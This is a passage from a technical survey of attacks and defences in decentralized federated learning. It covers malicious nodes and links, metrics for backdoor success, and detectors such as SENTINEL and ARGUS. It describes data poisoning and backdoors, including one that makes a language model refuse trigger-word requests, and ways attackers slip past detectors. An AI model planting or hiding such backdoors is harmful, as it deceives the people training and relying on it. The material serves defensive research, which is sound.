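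An attacker with more influence on each neighbour also has fewer neighbours, which weakens the argument about influence. In the example with 1,000 participants, the peer has a fifth of the influence over four models, while the client has a thousandth over all of them. The spread of malicious neighbours matters because some honest nodes will have several and others none. Raynal and colleagues rightly add that training between peers is only as robust as its least protected participant.

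The experiments also used networks with no theoretical guarantee of robustness. On the torus, the honest graph has an algebraic connectivity (μ) of 2 and some honest nodes have one malicious neighbour, which is exactly the point at which Gaucher and colleagues later proved that no guarantee is possible. The other network, two tight groups joined by a single link, is far past that point, with a μ of about 0.35. The nodes' clipping limits were either fixed, which Gaucher and colleagues show cannot be robust in general, or calculated with knowledge of which nodes were honest. The attacker also saw every message in the network. Raynal and colleagues call this very unlikely in practice, though they note that an attacker who is free to choose its neighbours could connect to everyone.

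Later work contradicts their suggestion that robustness and efficient communication may be incompatible. El Mrini and colleagues' random sampling avoided most of the communication without losing accuracy, and well-mixed fixed graphs can keep a high algebraic connectivity with few connections. But neither approach makes peers more robust than an honest server. Such a server can tolerate any malicious fraction below one half, compared with one third for fully connected peers by Gaucher and colleagues' measure, and random samples can contain a much larger share of attackers than the network does. The main argument for using peers is that the server might be dishonest, a case that Raynal and colleagues' comparison leaves out.

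### Attacks on the lines instead of the nodes

An attacker may alter messages between honest participants without controlling any participant. Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025) study these man-in-the-middle attacks in *RESIST*. In each round, the attacker can change the messages on a limited number of links into each node, and it can pick different links each time. A malicious node is a special case in which the attacker permanently controls all the links out of one node.

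The threshold applies to the number of attacked lines per node in each round, written c here, because counting every line ever attacked would badly overstate the threat. Suppose each node has eight neighbours and the attacker alters one incoming message per node in every round, moving to the next line each time. After eight rounds it has attacked every line in the network, but no node has received more than one false message in any round. The proof by Fang and colleagues covers both fixed and moving attacks, but they don't claim that moving attacks do more harm.

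In this method, each node computes a trimmed mean: it drops the c highest and c lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. Nodes can repeat this several times before each gradient step, which spreads information further and saves computation. The attacker cannot interfere with the gradient steps because each node performs them alone.

Dropping 2c values has the same effect as deleting 2c incoming lines at every node. The method requires that, whichever lines are deleted, at least one node can still reach all the others. On a ring, c = 1 already deletes both of a node's incoming lines, so no node receives any values from its neighbours. Ten fully connected nodes, each with nine incoming lines, can withstand two attacked lines per node (c = 2). At c = 3, each node keeps only three incoming lines, and the network could split into groups that no longer receive each other's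 values.

With link attacks, as with malicious nodes, some error remains when honest participants' data differ. But link attacks are easier to prevent. If honest nodes sign their messages, recipients can detect and discard altered ones, so the attacker can only delay or block messages. Signatures don't stop a malicious participant, who can sign a false update.

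## Measuring the damage in experiments

Proofs can put an upper bound on the harm attackers can do, but these bounds are often loose, and many methods in use have none. Researchers therefore also simulate attacks and test the resulting models. The damage they report depends on the test inputs, which nodes and rounds they count, and what they compare the attacked model with.

### Accuracy, accuracy lost and attack success

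Accuracy under attack is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right after training alongside attackers. Accuracy lost is the difference from a run without attackers. In a peer network each node has its own model, so Gabrielli and Tolomei average the difference over the h honest nodes:

ΔA = (1/h) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is node i's accuracy without the attack and Ãᵢ is its accuracy under attack.

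The measured damage depends on which method the researchers use in the run without attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), which introduced the BALANCE defence, compares nine methods on 20 nodes, 4 of them malicious, and reports the error rate of the worst honest node. On pictures of clothing, Krum had an error rate of 26% without attackers and 27% when attackers swapped labels, so the attack added one percentage point. Plain averaging had an error rate of 16% without attackers. Compared with that, Krum under attack was eleven points worse, but ten of those points come from using Krum and are present even if nobody attacks.

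A third comparison is with training alone. On handwritten digits, nodes that used the trimmed mean had an error rate of 81% under an attack tailored to it, compared with 29% for nodes that never exchanged models.

Accuracy can also fall below the level of guessing. In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had attackers relabel every digit as the next one. Under one defence, accuracy fell to 0.24%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. The model had presumably learned to tell the digits apart but to give them the attackers' labels.

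The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, added the trigger to images set aside for this test and removed those that really showed a zero, the attackers' target. Otherwise, a clean model would have scored about 10% by correctly recognising the zeros.

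Even with that correction, a clean model rarely scores exactly zero. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a language model refuse any request containing a trigger word. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and models trained without an attacker refused 5% of the time. The rate without an attack matters most when the attack is weak. Pham and colleagues found success rates between 10% and 20% in most of their settings, which they describe as 10 to 20 times the rate without attackers.

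An attack success rate means little without the accuracy on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues report both. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits under an attack that scales up the backdoored models before sending them. DFLTrust weights neighbours by how closely their models agree with the node's own, and DFL-Dual is Sun and colleagues' proposed defence.

| Defence | Type of model | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
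| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFLTrust | Convolutional network | 9.8% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | Convolutional network | 96.9% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Krum | Fully connected network | 93.6% | 0.67% |
| DFL-Dual | Convolutional network | 96.2% | 0.50% |

The first two attack success rates are almost equal, but the models are very different. The standard test set contains 980 zeros among 10,000 images, so a model that answers "zero" to everything is right 9.8% of the time. If zero was the attackers' target, such a model would also have an attack success rate of 100%, despite having no hidden behaviour. Anyone who tested it would notice that it was broken. The convolutional network trained with Multi-Krum has a true backdoor. Its accuracy is slightly above the 95.4% that plain averaging reached without attackers, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. With a simpler network, Multi-Krum stopped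 the same attack almost completely.

### Which honest nodes suffer

An attack on a peer network may harm only some of the honest nodes, as in the ring experiment of Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues. Averaging results over the honest nodes hides this. If 14 of 15 honest nodes reach 97% accuracy and the last reaches 10%, the average is still 91%. The BALANCE evaluation therefore reports the maximum error rate and maximum attack success rate over all honest nodes.

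In the language-model experiment, with 16 nodes and one attacker, the worst-affected honest node ended with an attack success rate of 78%. The attacker's direct neighbours averaged 48% to 63%, depending on the model and data. None of these nodes had trained on a poisoned example.

The highest error rate among the nodes tends to grow with the number of nodes, even when nothing else changes. If error rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the worst of 16 nodes will be about 1.8 points above the average, and the worst of 100 about 2.5 points above it. Comparing the worst nodes of two networks is therefore fair only if the networks are similar in size or the error rates of those nodes differ by a lot.

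The spread between honest nodes is a separate measure. Researchers usually give it as the standard deviation of the nodes' accuracies, or as the consensus error, which compares the models themselves:

consensus error = (1/h) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

Here wᵢ is node i's final model and w̄ is the average honest model. The spread can be small even when the result is bad, since all the nodes may have agreed on a bad model. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) describes a protocol in which honest nodes first agree on a common set of updates and then combine them identically. The spread is zero by design, so if attackers corrupt the result, every honest node ends up with the same corrupted model.

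Gabrielli and Tolomei also measure how far an attack moves the honest models. They train twice from the same starting point, with the same data and random choices, once with attackers and once without. The drift is the average distance between each honest node's two models. Drift can reveal an attack's influence before accuracy changes, but some large changes in the parameters barely affect a model's answers, and a backdoor may need only a small change.

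To show how far damage travels, researchers can group honest nodes by their distance from the nearest attacker, counted in hops along the network's lines. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) models this spread. A backdoor advances at most one hop per round and, along the way, weakens at each hop by a factor of roughly

(1 − λ)/d

where d is the average number of neighbours and λ is the share of the backdoor's strength that an honest node loses in a round. With four neighbours and λ = 0.1, about 1% of the original strength is left after three hops.

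That estimate is too reassuring for a well-connected network, where the backdoor arrives along many paths and the attacker renews it every round. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) made one node an attacker in a network of 16 that was learning to classify small photographs. The attack success rate averaged over 80% among the attacker's neighbours and over 60% among all honest nodes. If the averages were exactly 80% and 60% and the attacker had four neighbours, the other 11 honest nodes would still average about 53%. On a ring, by contrast, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that the backdoor survived for only a few hops.

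An attacker's influence spreads at most one hop per round, which affects how long an experiment must run. In a ring of 50 nodes, the node opposite the attacker is 25 hops away, so an experiment that stops after 20 rounds will show no damage there, regardless of the defence.

### Which rounds count

Damage can appear late. In the language-model experiment, the worst node's attack success rate stayed close to normal for twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so a shorter experiment would have missed the attack. Most backdoor studies report the rate in the final round, which can also be misleading because the rate may rise and fall as honest updates erase the backdoor and malicious ones restore it.

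Chen and colleagues therefore use the last 10% of rounds. If those are K rounds and aₜ is the attack success rate in round t, they calculate a mean and a measure of fluctuation:

μ = (1/K) Σₜ aₜ

σ = √[(1/K) Σₜ (aₜ − μ)²]

They call μ the backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA) and σ the backdoor specificity variance (BSV). Because of the square root, σ is in fact a standard deviation. For untargeted attacks, they put the accuracy lost in each round in place of aₜ and call the results BDA and BDV. (The formulas above correct a slip. As printed, the sums include one round more than the number they are divided by. After 100 rounds they add up 11 values and divide by 10, so a constant success rate of 95% would come out as 104.5%.)

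Suppose the attack success rate alternates between 20% and 90% over the last ten rounds and ends on 90%. A paper that reports the final round will give 90%, but it would have given 20% if training had stopped one round earlier. The mean over the ten rounds is 55%, and the standard deviation is 35 points.

The mean and standard deviation (σ) don't depend on the order of the rounds. Five rounds at 20% followed by five at 90% have the same mean (55%) and standard deviation (35 points) as ten rounds that alternate between the two rates. But in the first case the backdoor has become established, and 90% is the better forecast. A plot of all the rounds would separate the two cases. σ also doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs. If the rate stays at 90% in one run and at 10% in the next, σ is zero for both.

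In a peer network, the order of calculation also matters. Suppose two honest nodes alternate between 20% and 90%, but in opposite rounds. Taking the worst node in each round and then averaging across rounds gives 90%. Averaging each node's rounds first and then taking the worst node gives 55%. The 90% applies to an attacker who can pick a new victim every round, and the 55% to one who targets a particular node.

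Chen and colleagues also calculate the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on clean inputs, and recommend reporting an attack's success and stability together with the loss of accuracy it causes. One of the backdoors they tested reached a high BSA on shopping records, but accuracy on clean inputs collapsed at the same fraction of malicious participants, which would make the attack hard to hide.

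### Why the worst attack matters more than the average

An attacker can choose the attack, so a defence that stops six attacks out of seven may offer little protection. The BALANCE evaluation shows how far a defence's average error across attacks can fall below its error under the worst one. The seven attacks swap labels, alter the training inputs, send random noise, target Krum, target the trimmed mean, plant a backdoor or exploit BALANCE itself. The averages below are calculated from the published error rates of the worst honest node on handwritten digits. UBAR is the defence by Guo and colleagues in which nodes test models on their own data. LEARN is based on the trimmed-mean method of El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

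| Method | Error without attack | Average over seven attacks | Worst of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10% | 24% | 90% |
| UBAR | 14% | 25% | 90% |
| LEARN | 10% | 26% | 57% |
| Median | 14% | 46% | 66% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Krum and UBAR have slightly lower average error rates than LEARN. But both do no better than guessing when attackers alter training inputs, while LEARN's worst error rate is 57%. UBAR's error rate reaches 90% under this attack even when only 2 of the 20 nodes are malicious.

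The average also depends on how many easy attacks a researcher includes, whereas adding attacks can never lower the worst error rate. If the evaluation had contained seven more attacks under which UBAR's error rate stayed at 14%, its average would have fallen from 25% to below 20% without any improvement in the defence.

BALANCE's worst error rate in its original evaluation was 11%, but a newer attack raised it much further. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) reports an attack that sends models just inside the distance at which a node still accepts them. BALANCE's error rate rose to 90% with a wide acceptance distance, 57% with half that distance and 34% with a quarter of it. The original evaluation used a still smaller distance, so its 11% may be right for its own settings. But the result depends on the distance the node's owner chooses, and too small a distance also shuts out honest models.

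A fair comparison would test each defence against an attack designed to defeat it. The attack designed against BALANCE does the most damage to BALANCE, but leaves UBAR's error rate at 14%. This result doesn't show how much damage an attacker who had studied UBAR could do.

### Fifty defences and six pitfalls

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed how the inventors of 50 defences for federated learning had tested them. They identified six pitfalls:

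| Pitfall | How common it is among the 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Data on which attacks do little harm | About 30% rely on MNIST, the handwritten digits |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% |
| No test with very many clients, as in phone systems | 76% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels | About 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

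They then retested three defences, the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% malicious clients. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the predictions. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by using stored updates to estimate what training without the attackers would have produced.

Results vary with the dataset. Under an attack called Stat-Opt, which pushes in a fixed direction against the honest average, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. FedRecover raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below its original level, but left a CIFAR-10 model 19 points below its original level.

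Attacks can badly damage learning on MNIST, so Khan and colleagues' description of it as "intrinsically robust" is too strong. In the BALANCE evaluation's MNIST experiment, peers trained on uneven data for 2,000 rounds. Plain averaging had an error rate of about 90% under six of the seven attacks, and an attack tailored to the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 11% to 81%. Digits are easy to learn, which helps a defence, so an evaluation has to include an undefended system under the same attack to separate the effect of the data from that of the defence.

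**Similar clients.** Researchers usually take one dataset and divide it among simulated clients. One common way puts the clients into groups, each with extra examples of one class, so that clients in the same group have very similar data. Another draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives clients different amounts of data and often leaves out some classes altogether. Khan and colleagues consider this closer to real data. They compared the two on pictures of clothing, using the trimmed mean:

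| Way of dividing the data | Heterogeneity | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Stat-Opt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | low | 89% | 84% |
| Groups | high | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | low | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet | high | 86% | 59% |

The four results lie within five points of each other without an attack but differ by up to 25 points under attack, because a malicious update is harder to spot when the honest ones differ widely. Several evaluations of peer-to-peer defences, including those of BALANCE and DFL-Dual, used the group method to divide data.

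**Training algorithm.** In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round, whereas in federated averaging it takes many local steps. The FedRecover paper reports that Stat-Opt lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% when training with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds. With federated averaging and the same defence, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. They conclude that faster training leaves attackers less time. But the number of local steps and other training settings also differed, so time may not be the whole explanation.

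**Number of clients.** To test at the scale of a phone system, Khan and colleagues used questions from the website Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 of them taking part in each round. The server used plain averaging. The Stat-Opt attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean 60,000 people's devices, but had no effect when fewer than 2% were.

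This doesn't make plain averaging safe. With 2% malicious clients, a random group of 50 contains at least one attacker in 64% of rounds. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one attacker who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. Stat-Opt didn't exploit this, and an attack that did might have caused damage where Stat-Opt caused none.

Even two strong attacks can give different results. On the most uneven clothing data, accuracy fell to 59% under Stat-Opt but to 51% under Dyn-Opt, which searches in every round for the largest change that can get past the rule. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector in which malicious clients send almost exactly the update that the server predicts for them. It often escaped detection and caused FLDetector to remove honest clients instead. Such mistakes make later repairs less effective. When the detector missed 30%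 of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover restored accuracy to only 67%, compared with 82% before the attack.

**Individual clients and classes.** On handwriting from 300 people, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%. Averages over classes of input can mislead as well. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class except one and compared the results with those for the full dataset:

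| Measure | Full data, no attack | Full data, attack | Uneven classes, no attack | Uneven classes, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Average of the ten classes' accuracies | 71% | 43% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on the class left intact | 76% | 17% | 86% | 64% |

In the system with uneven classes, the result comes mostly from the one common class. Overall accuracy falls by 20 points, compared with 28 in the other system, and ends up higher, so the system looks more robust. But average accuracy on the nine rare classes, which in a hospital could be rare diseases, falls from about 48% to 23%.

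Khan and colleagues warn that the pitfalls create a false sense of security, but the pitfalls don't all distort results in the same direction. Easy data, similar clients and weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. A slow algorithm makes the damage look larger, as does a small simulation with an implausibly high share of attackers. The percentages describe how researchers ran their tests and don't show how many of their conclusions were wrong. Finding that out would require retesting all 50 defences, and Khan and colleagues retested three.

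### Could one score rank defences?

A single score would make it easier to choose a defence, but it has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. Sun and colleagues tested defences on pictures of clothing, against a backdoor whose trigger the attackers split into parts. A peer-to-peer version of FLDetector reached 85.0% accuracy with an attack success rate of 4.2%. IOS, which repeatedly discards the model furthest from the average, reached 82.1% accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.9%. FLDetector ranks higher if the score is accuracy minus attack success rate (80.8 against 80.2), but IOS ranks higher if the attack success rate counts double (78.3 against 76.6).

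The right weight depends on what the model is for. An alternative is to set a minimum accuracy, then rank the defences that reach it by their worst attack success rate. This makes the value judgement explicit, although someone still has to choose the minimum.

A score for a single malicious fraction also does not show the damage at other fractions. Suppose defence A loses 2 points of accuracy with up to 20% attackers and 80 points beyond that, while defence B always loses 10 points. A does better than B in a test at 20% but worse in a test at 30%. Averaging the two tests favours B, even though A is better for an operator who is confident that attackers will stay below 20%. A curve of damage against the malicious fraction would let each operator compare defences over the range they expect.

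A score also doesn't show how much communication a method needs or what information it assumes nodes have. By round 2,000, LEARN's nodes exchange updates 11 times per round and then models once, while BALANCE's nodes exchange models only once. Sun and colleagues give Multi-Krum the number of malicious neighbours each node has, and the BALANCE evaluation gives Krum, the trimmed mean and UBAR the same information. A real node wouldn't have it, so these methods might do worse in practice than their results suggest.

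## The probability that a malicious participant is caught

A robust aggregation rule limits the harm an attacker does in one round, but the attacker remains in the next round. Some systems also try to identify malicious participants and expel them. How well this works depends on how often they check participants, how reliable each check is and how the attacker behaves between checks.

### Random checks and the price of cheating

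Suppose a system picks each training step for checking with probability q and repeats the computation, and a check always exposes a false result. One bad step then escapes with probability 1 − q. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching an attacker who takes k bad steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 5%, the probability of catching the attacker is 5% for a single bad step, about half for 14 steps and about 95% for 60. On average, a check first exposes the attacker at the 20th bad step. The formula is the same as the one for risk that accumulates over rounds, but here the attacker bears the risk. Checking at this rate offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one bad step, such as one who plants a backdoor by replacing the model near the end of training.

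Checks can also deter. Suppose each bad step that escapes earns the attacker g, and getting caught costs L. A single bad step earns (1 − q)g − qL on average, so cheating does not pay if

L > g × (1 − q)/q

The penalty L has to exceed 19 times the gain g from one step if q = 5%, and nine times if q = 10%. Planning a longer attack doesn't change this condition. An attacker who intends k bad steps and stops when caught expects to gain g × (1 − q)/q × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ] and to lose L × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ], and the factor in square brackets cancels when the two are compared. If a check exposes only half of the false results, a q of 5% is effectively 2.5%, and the penalty has to exceed 39 times the gain.

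Penalising participants who are caught works best against those who want to be paid for work they skipped. If skipping a step saves one dollar, a deposit of 20 dollars removes the incentive. But a saboteur may gain far more from outside the system than any deposit is worth. Someone who can return under a new name also loses little by being expelled.

### Random validators and bans

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built random checks into a peer-to-peer protocol that needs no trusted participant. All peers have access to the whole training set. A step goes like this:

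1. A public random seed determines which examples each peer uses, so anyone can repeat its computation.
2. Each peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the peer changed the gradient afterwards.
3. The peers combine their gradients with a rule that limits the pull of outlying ones. Each peer does this for one slice of the gradient.
4. The peers jointly generate a random number that no attacker can predict or control. It selects one or more validators and a peer for each of them to check.
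5. Each validator repeats its target's computation instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step. If the hashes differ, it accuses the target.
6. All peers then repeat the disputed computation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

Attackers could also falsify the slices they combine. To test for this, the peers draw a random direction only after the results are fixed, and each peer uses it to calculate and publish one number per slice. If a slice is correct, its numbers add up to zero.

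A peer that refuses to send data to one other peer leaves no evidence for the rest. The protocol therefore lets any peer remove another, but the peer that does so is removed too. If attackers are in the minority, using this rule against honest peers reduces the attackers' share of the group. For example, if 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them removes an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, and the malicious fraction falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

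Gorbunov and colleagues tested this setting, 7 attackers among 16 peers, on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked in every step, and never accused anyone when they served as validators. With one validator per step, and assuming the draw picks two different peers, the chance of catching a given attacker in its first step of attacking is 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75%. Repeating this calculation as the group shrinks gives an average of 37 steps to remove all seven. In the experiments, all seven were usually removed within 150 steps.

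With one validator, the model recovered from every attack except one, in which the attackers hide their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Recovering from that attack required two validators, which use an eighth of the computing power. Starting the attacks at step 10,000 or attacking only periodically made no significant difference. Without attackers, the protocol reduced accuracy by at most 0.6%. A second test, on the language model ALBERT-large, left out the attack that had required two validators. Some of the other attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted.

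The number of validators has to grow with the network. With 700 attackers among 1,600 peers and a single validator, an attacker would take nearly 3,000 bad steps on average before being banned. But as long as the chance of a ban stays above zero, the expected number of bad steps is finite. Gorbunov and colleagues use this to prove that training can reach any desired accuracy, whereas robust aggregation rules on heterogeneous data leave an error that further training cannot remove.

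The result depends on the shared training set, because a validator can't repeat the computations of hospitals that keep their records private. Comparing hashes also requires the repeated computation to match to the last digit, which is hard to ensure across different graphics processors. A check confirms only that a peer processed its examples correctly, so it would miss poisoned examples in the public data.

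### False alarms and base rates

When nobody can repeat a participant's work to check it, a system has to judge participants by how unusual their updates look, and it will sometimes be wrong. Recall is the share of attackers that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged participants who are attackers. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest participants who are flagged. Time to detection is the number of steps between an attacker's first bad step and its expulsion.

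When attackers are rare, most of the participants a detector expels can be honest, even if it has high recall and a low false-alarm rate. The table shows a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate among 1,000 participants.

| Attackers | Attackers expelled | Honest participants expelled | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 250 | 237.5 | 7.5 | 97% |

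The detector is the same in all three rows. Experiments usually have many attackers, so the precision measured in them is a poor guide to the precision in a network where 1% of participants are malicious.

False alarms also accumulate. If a detector tests every participant in every round, and each test has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it flags 63% of honest participants at least once in 100 rounds. Designers therefore require several flags before a ban, so an attacker can be flagged more than once and still take part.

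Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 score is 65% for the first row of the table. It also depends on the share of attackers, because precision does.

### SENTINEL and models split across machines

A large language model may not fit on a volunteer's machine, so pipeline parallelism gives each worker only a few of the model's layers, called a stage. Each worker receives intermediate results (activations) from the previous stage, processes them and sends its output to the next. Gradients then travel back through the stages in reverse order. Averaging rules can't protect these messages because the workers don't average them, and one false message can distort what every later stage computes.

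In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted verifiers between the stages. They argue that random checks are too slow because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. A verifier keeps a running average of the messages from each stage and measures how far each new message is from it, using four kinds of distance. It sets limits on these distances based on the spread of recent normal messages. A worker that exceeds a limit a hundredfold is banned at once. Each smaller violation counts as one strike, five strikes lead to a ban, and 100 consecutive steps without a violation cancel one strike.

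The main experiment trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with 8 workers each. Two of the 8 were malicious. The table gives some of the results. Without an attack, the loss on held-out text was 3.82.

| What attackers sent | F1 | Steps until ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations of zero | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
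| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with 30% of signs flipped | 94% | 71 | 3.84 | 4.57 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients hidden in normal variation | 88% | 230 | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL's F1 was at least 88% for all 12 attacks on activations, but it completely missed 4 of the 12 attacks on gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and prove under simplified conditions that the harm is proportional to the detection limit. The worst undetected attack raised the loss by 0.17, compared with nearly 8 for the worst attack on an undefended model. An increase of 0.17 still matters, because it means the model gives the correct next word-piece about 16%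 less probability (as a geometric average). The increase is also much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was less than 0.01 in the two cases that were repeated.

Larger tests gave mixed results. When 37.5% of workers were malicious and the model had 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL found every worker that sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%, the same as if it had flagged every worker. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it found 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than in a run without attacks.

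Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and imitates the running average while drifting away from it. SENTINEL caught this attacker every time. However, the attack was strong enough to double the loss of an undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do just below the limits.

The set-up also helps the defence. The verifiers are trusted, only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and every stage has exactly two attackers among its eight workers. The even spread matters because the method needs an honest majority in each stage. If the 32 attackers were assigned at random to the 128 places, an average of 1.7 of the 16 stages would have at least four attackers and so no honest majority.

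### ARGUS and neighbours that compare triggers

Backdoors are harder to detect this way because a poisoned model can look normal. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas et al.) proposes ARGUS, in which each node searches the models it receives for a trigger, a small patch that makes the model give one particular answer when added to the node's own images. If the node finds one, it checks whether the sender's other neighbours have found a similar patch, and rejects the model if enough of them have.

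Comparing triggers matters because uneven data cause many false alarms. A node with mostly cat images will produce a model that leans towards "cat", which its neighbours may mistake for a backdoor. But each neighbour searches with different images, so the false triggers they find look random and differ, while a real backdoor leads them all to roughly the same patch. On the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, nodes rejected over 80% of all updates when each relied only on its own search, and 14% when they compared triggers.

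With 2 attackers among 16 nodes, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate on that data from 78% to 7%, and from 72% to 2% on moderately uneven data. It did much worse in a fully connected network of eight nodes, four of them malicious. A rejection there needed three confirmations, so all four honest nodes had to find matching triggers. They rejected only 16% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded 26% of the time.

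A node suspects a neighbour after rejecting two of its updates in a row, and permanently ejects that neighbour after rejecting at least one more in the next three rounds. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, nodes rejected 1.1% of honest updates and 80% of malicious ones. If rejections are independent from round to round, these rates give bounds on the probability of ejecting an honest neighbour and the probability of failing to eject a malicious one.

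The chance that an honest neighbour is rejected twice in a row and then at least once in the next three rounds is 0.011² × 3.3%, or about 4 in a million. Such a sequence can begin in 48 of 50 rounds, so the chance of a wrongful ejection over those 50 rounds is at most 0.02%.

For an attacker, the proof divides the run into blocks of six rounds. It counts only blocks that begin with an accepted update, continue with two rejections and contain at least one more rejection in the last three rounds. This has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8² × 0.992, or 12.7%. If E is the number of connections between honest nodes and attackers, every honest neighbour has ejected every attacker, except with probability φ, after

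T = 6 × ⌈ln(E/φ) / ln(1/(1 − 0.127))⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. With six connections and φ = 1%, T is 288 rounds, longer than the 160 rounds of training. The bound is very loose, since it ignores most of the ways in which an ejection can happen. Following the rule step by step gives an average of about four rounds for one neighbour to eject one attacker.

Even that average may be too optimistic, because the 80% includes automatic rejections of neighbours that a node already suspected or had ejected. The rate before ejection could be lower. False alarms also tend to come in runs. With the correlation that Biswas and colleagues measured, the bound on the probability that a node wrongly ejects a particular neighbour rises from 0.02% to 0.62%. The 14 honest nodes have about 36 such relationships between them, so the bound on at least one wrongful ejection in 50 rounds is about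 22%.

The false-alarm rate also varies with the data. On handwritten characters, nodes rejected 27% of honest updates. Attackers sent only about one in seven updates, so most rejected updates must have come from honest nodes. Accuracy was still within a percentage point of what nodes would reach if they knew who the attackers were. But that accuracy is an average over honest nodes, so it doesn't show whether other nodes stopped accepting updates from a node with unusual data.

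### Attackers who act rarely or start late

A detector that looks for persistent misbehaviour gives attackers a reason to misbehave only sometimes. Rahnama and Antsaklis use an "attack probability" to measure how often they do so. In their method, nodes estimate an attack's parameters from the statistics of the messages they receive. The nodes then correct for the false data instead of expelling the sender, because removing a node can break the connections that the others need to reach agreement.

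Attacking less often lets an attacker take more bad steps before a statistical test catches it, but not before a random check does. Under random checks with q = 5%, the attacker gets 20 bad steps on average, whether it takes them in a row or one a week. A statistical test detects a shift in an average. Suppose each false message is off by as much as honest messages normally vary, and the test requires a shift of three standard errors. An attacker who always lies is caught after about 9 messages. One who lies a tenth of the time shifts the average by only a tenth as much, so catching it takes about 900 messages. About 90 of those are false, ten times as many as the first attacker sent.

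Attackers can also exploit rules that disregard earlier violations after good behaviour. SENTINEL never bans a worker that behaves for 100 steps after each mild violation, although the verifier still detects each violation and can limit its effect. ARGUS suspects a participant only after two rejections in a row, so an attacker who sends a clean model every other round would almost never come under suspicion. At the measured rate, the attacker's neighbours would still reject four fifths of the poisoned models and accept the rest.

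Backdoors suit this kind of attacker because they fade slowly. In a test without a defence, Biswas and colleagues had one attacker stop attacking after 100 rounds. The average attack success rate fell by only 30 points over the next 80 rounds and rose again quickly when the attacker resumed. Even when honest nodes rejected three quarters of the attacker's updates throughout, the backdoor reached a success rate of 34%.

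An attacker can also behave well at first. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 nodes in a ring, 33 of them malicious, for 500 rounds. Its hidden attackers behave honestly for 20 rounds, then send the average of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount. Each node compares the latest models from its 66 predecessors with their median, discards those that differ from it mainly in a single parameter, and averages the 33 that do best on its own data.

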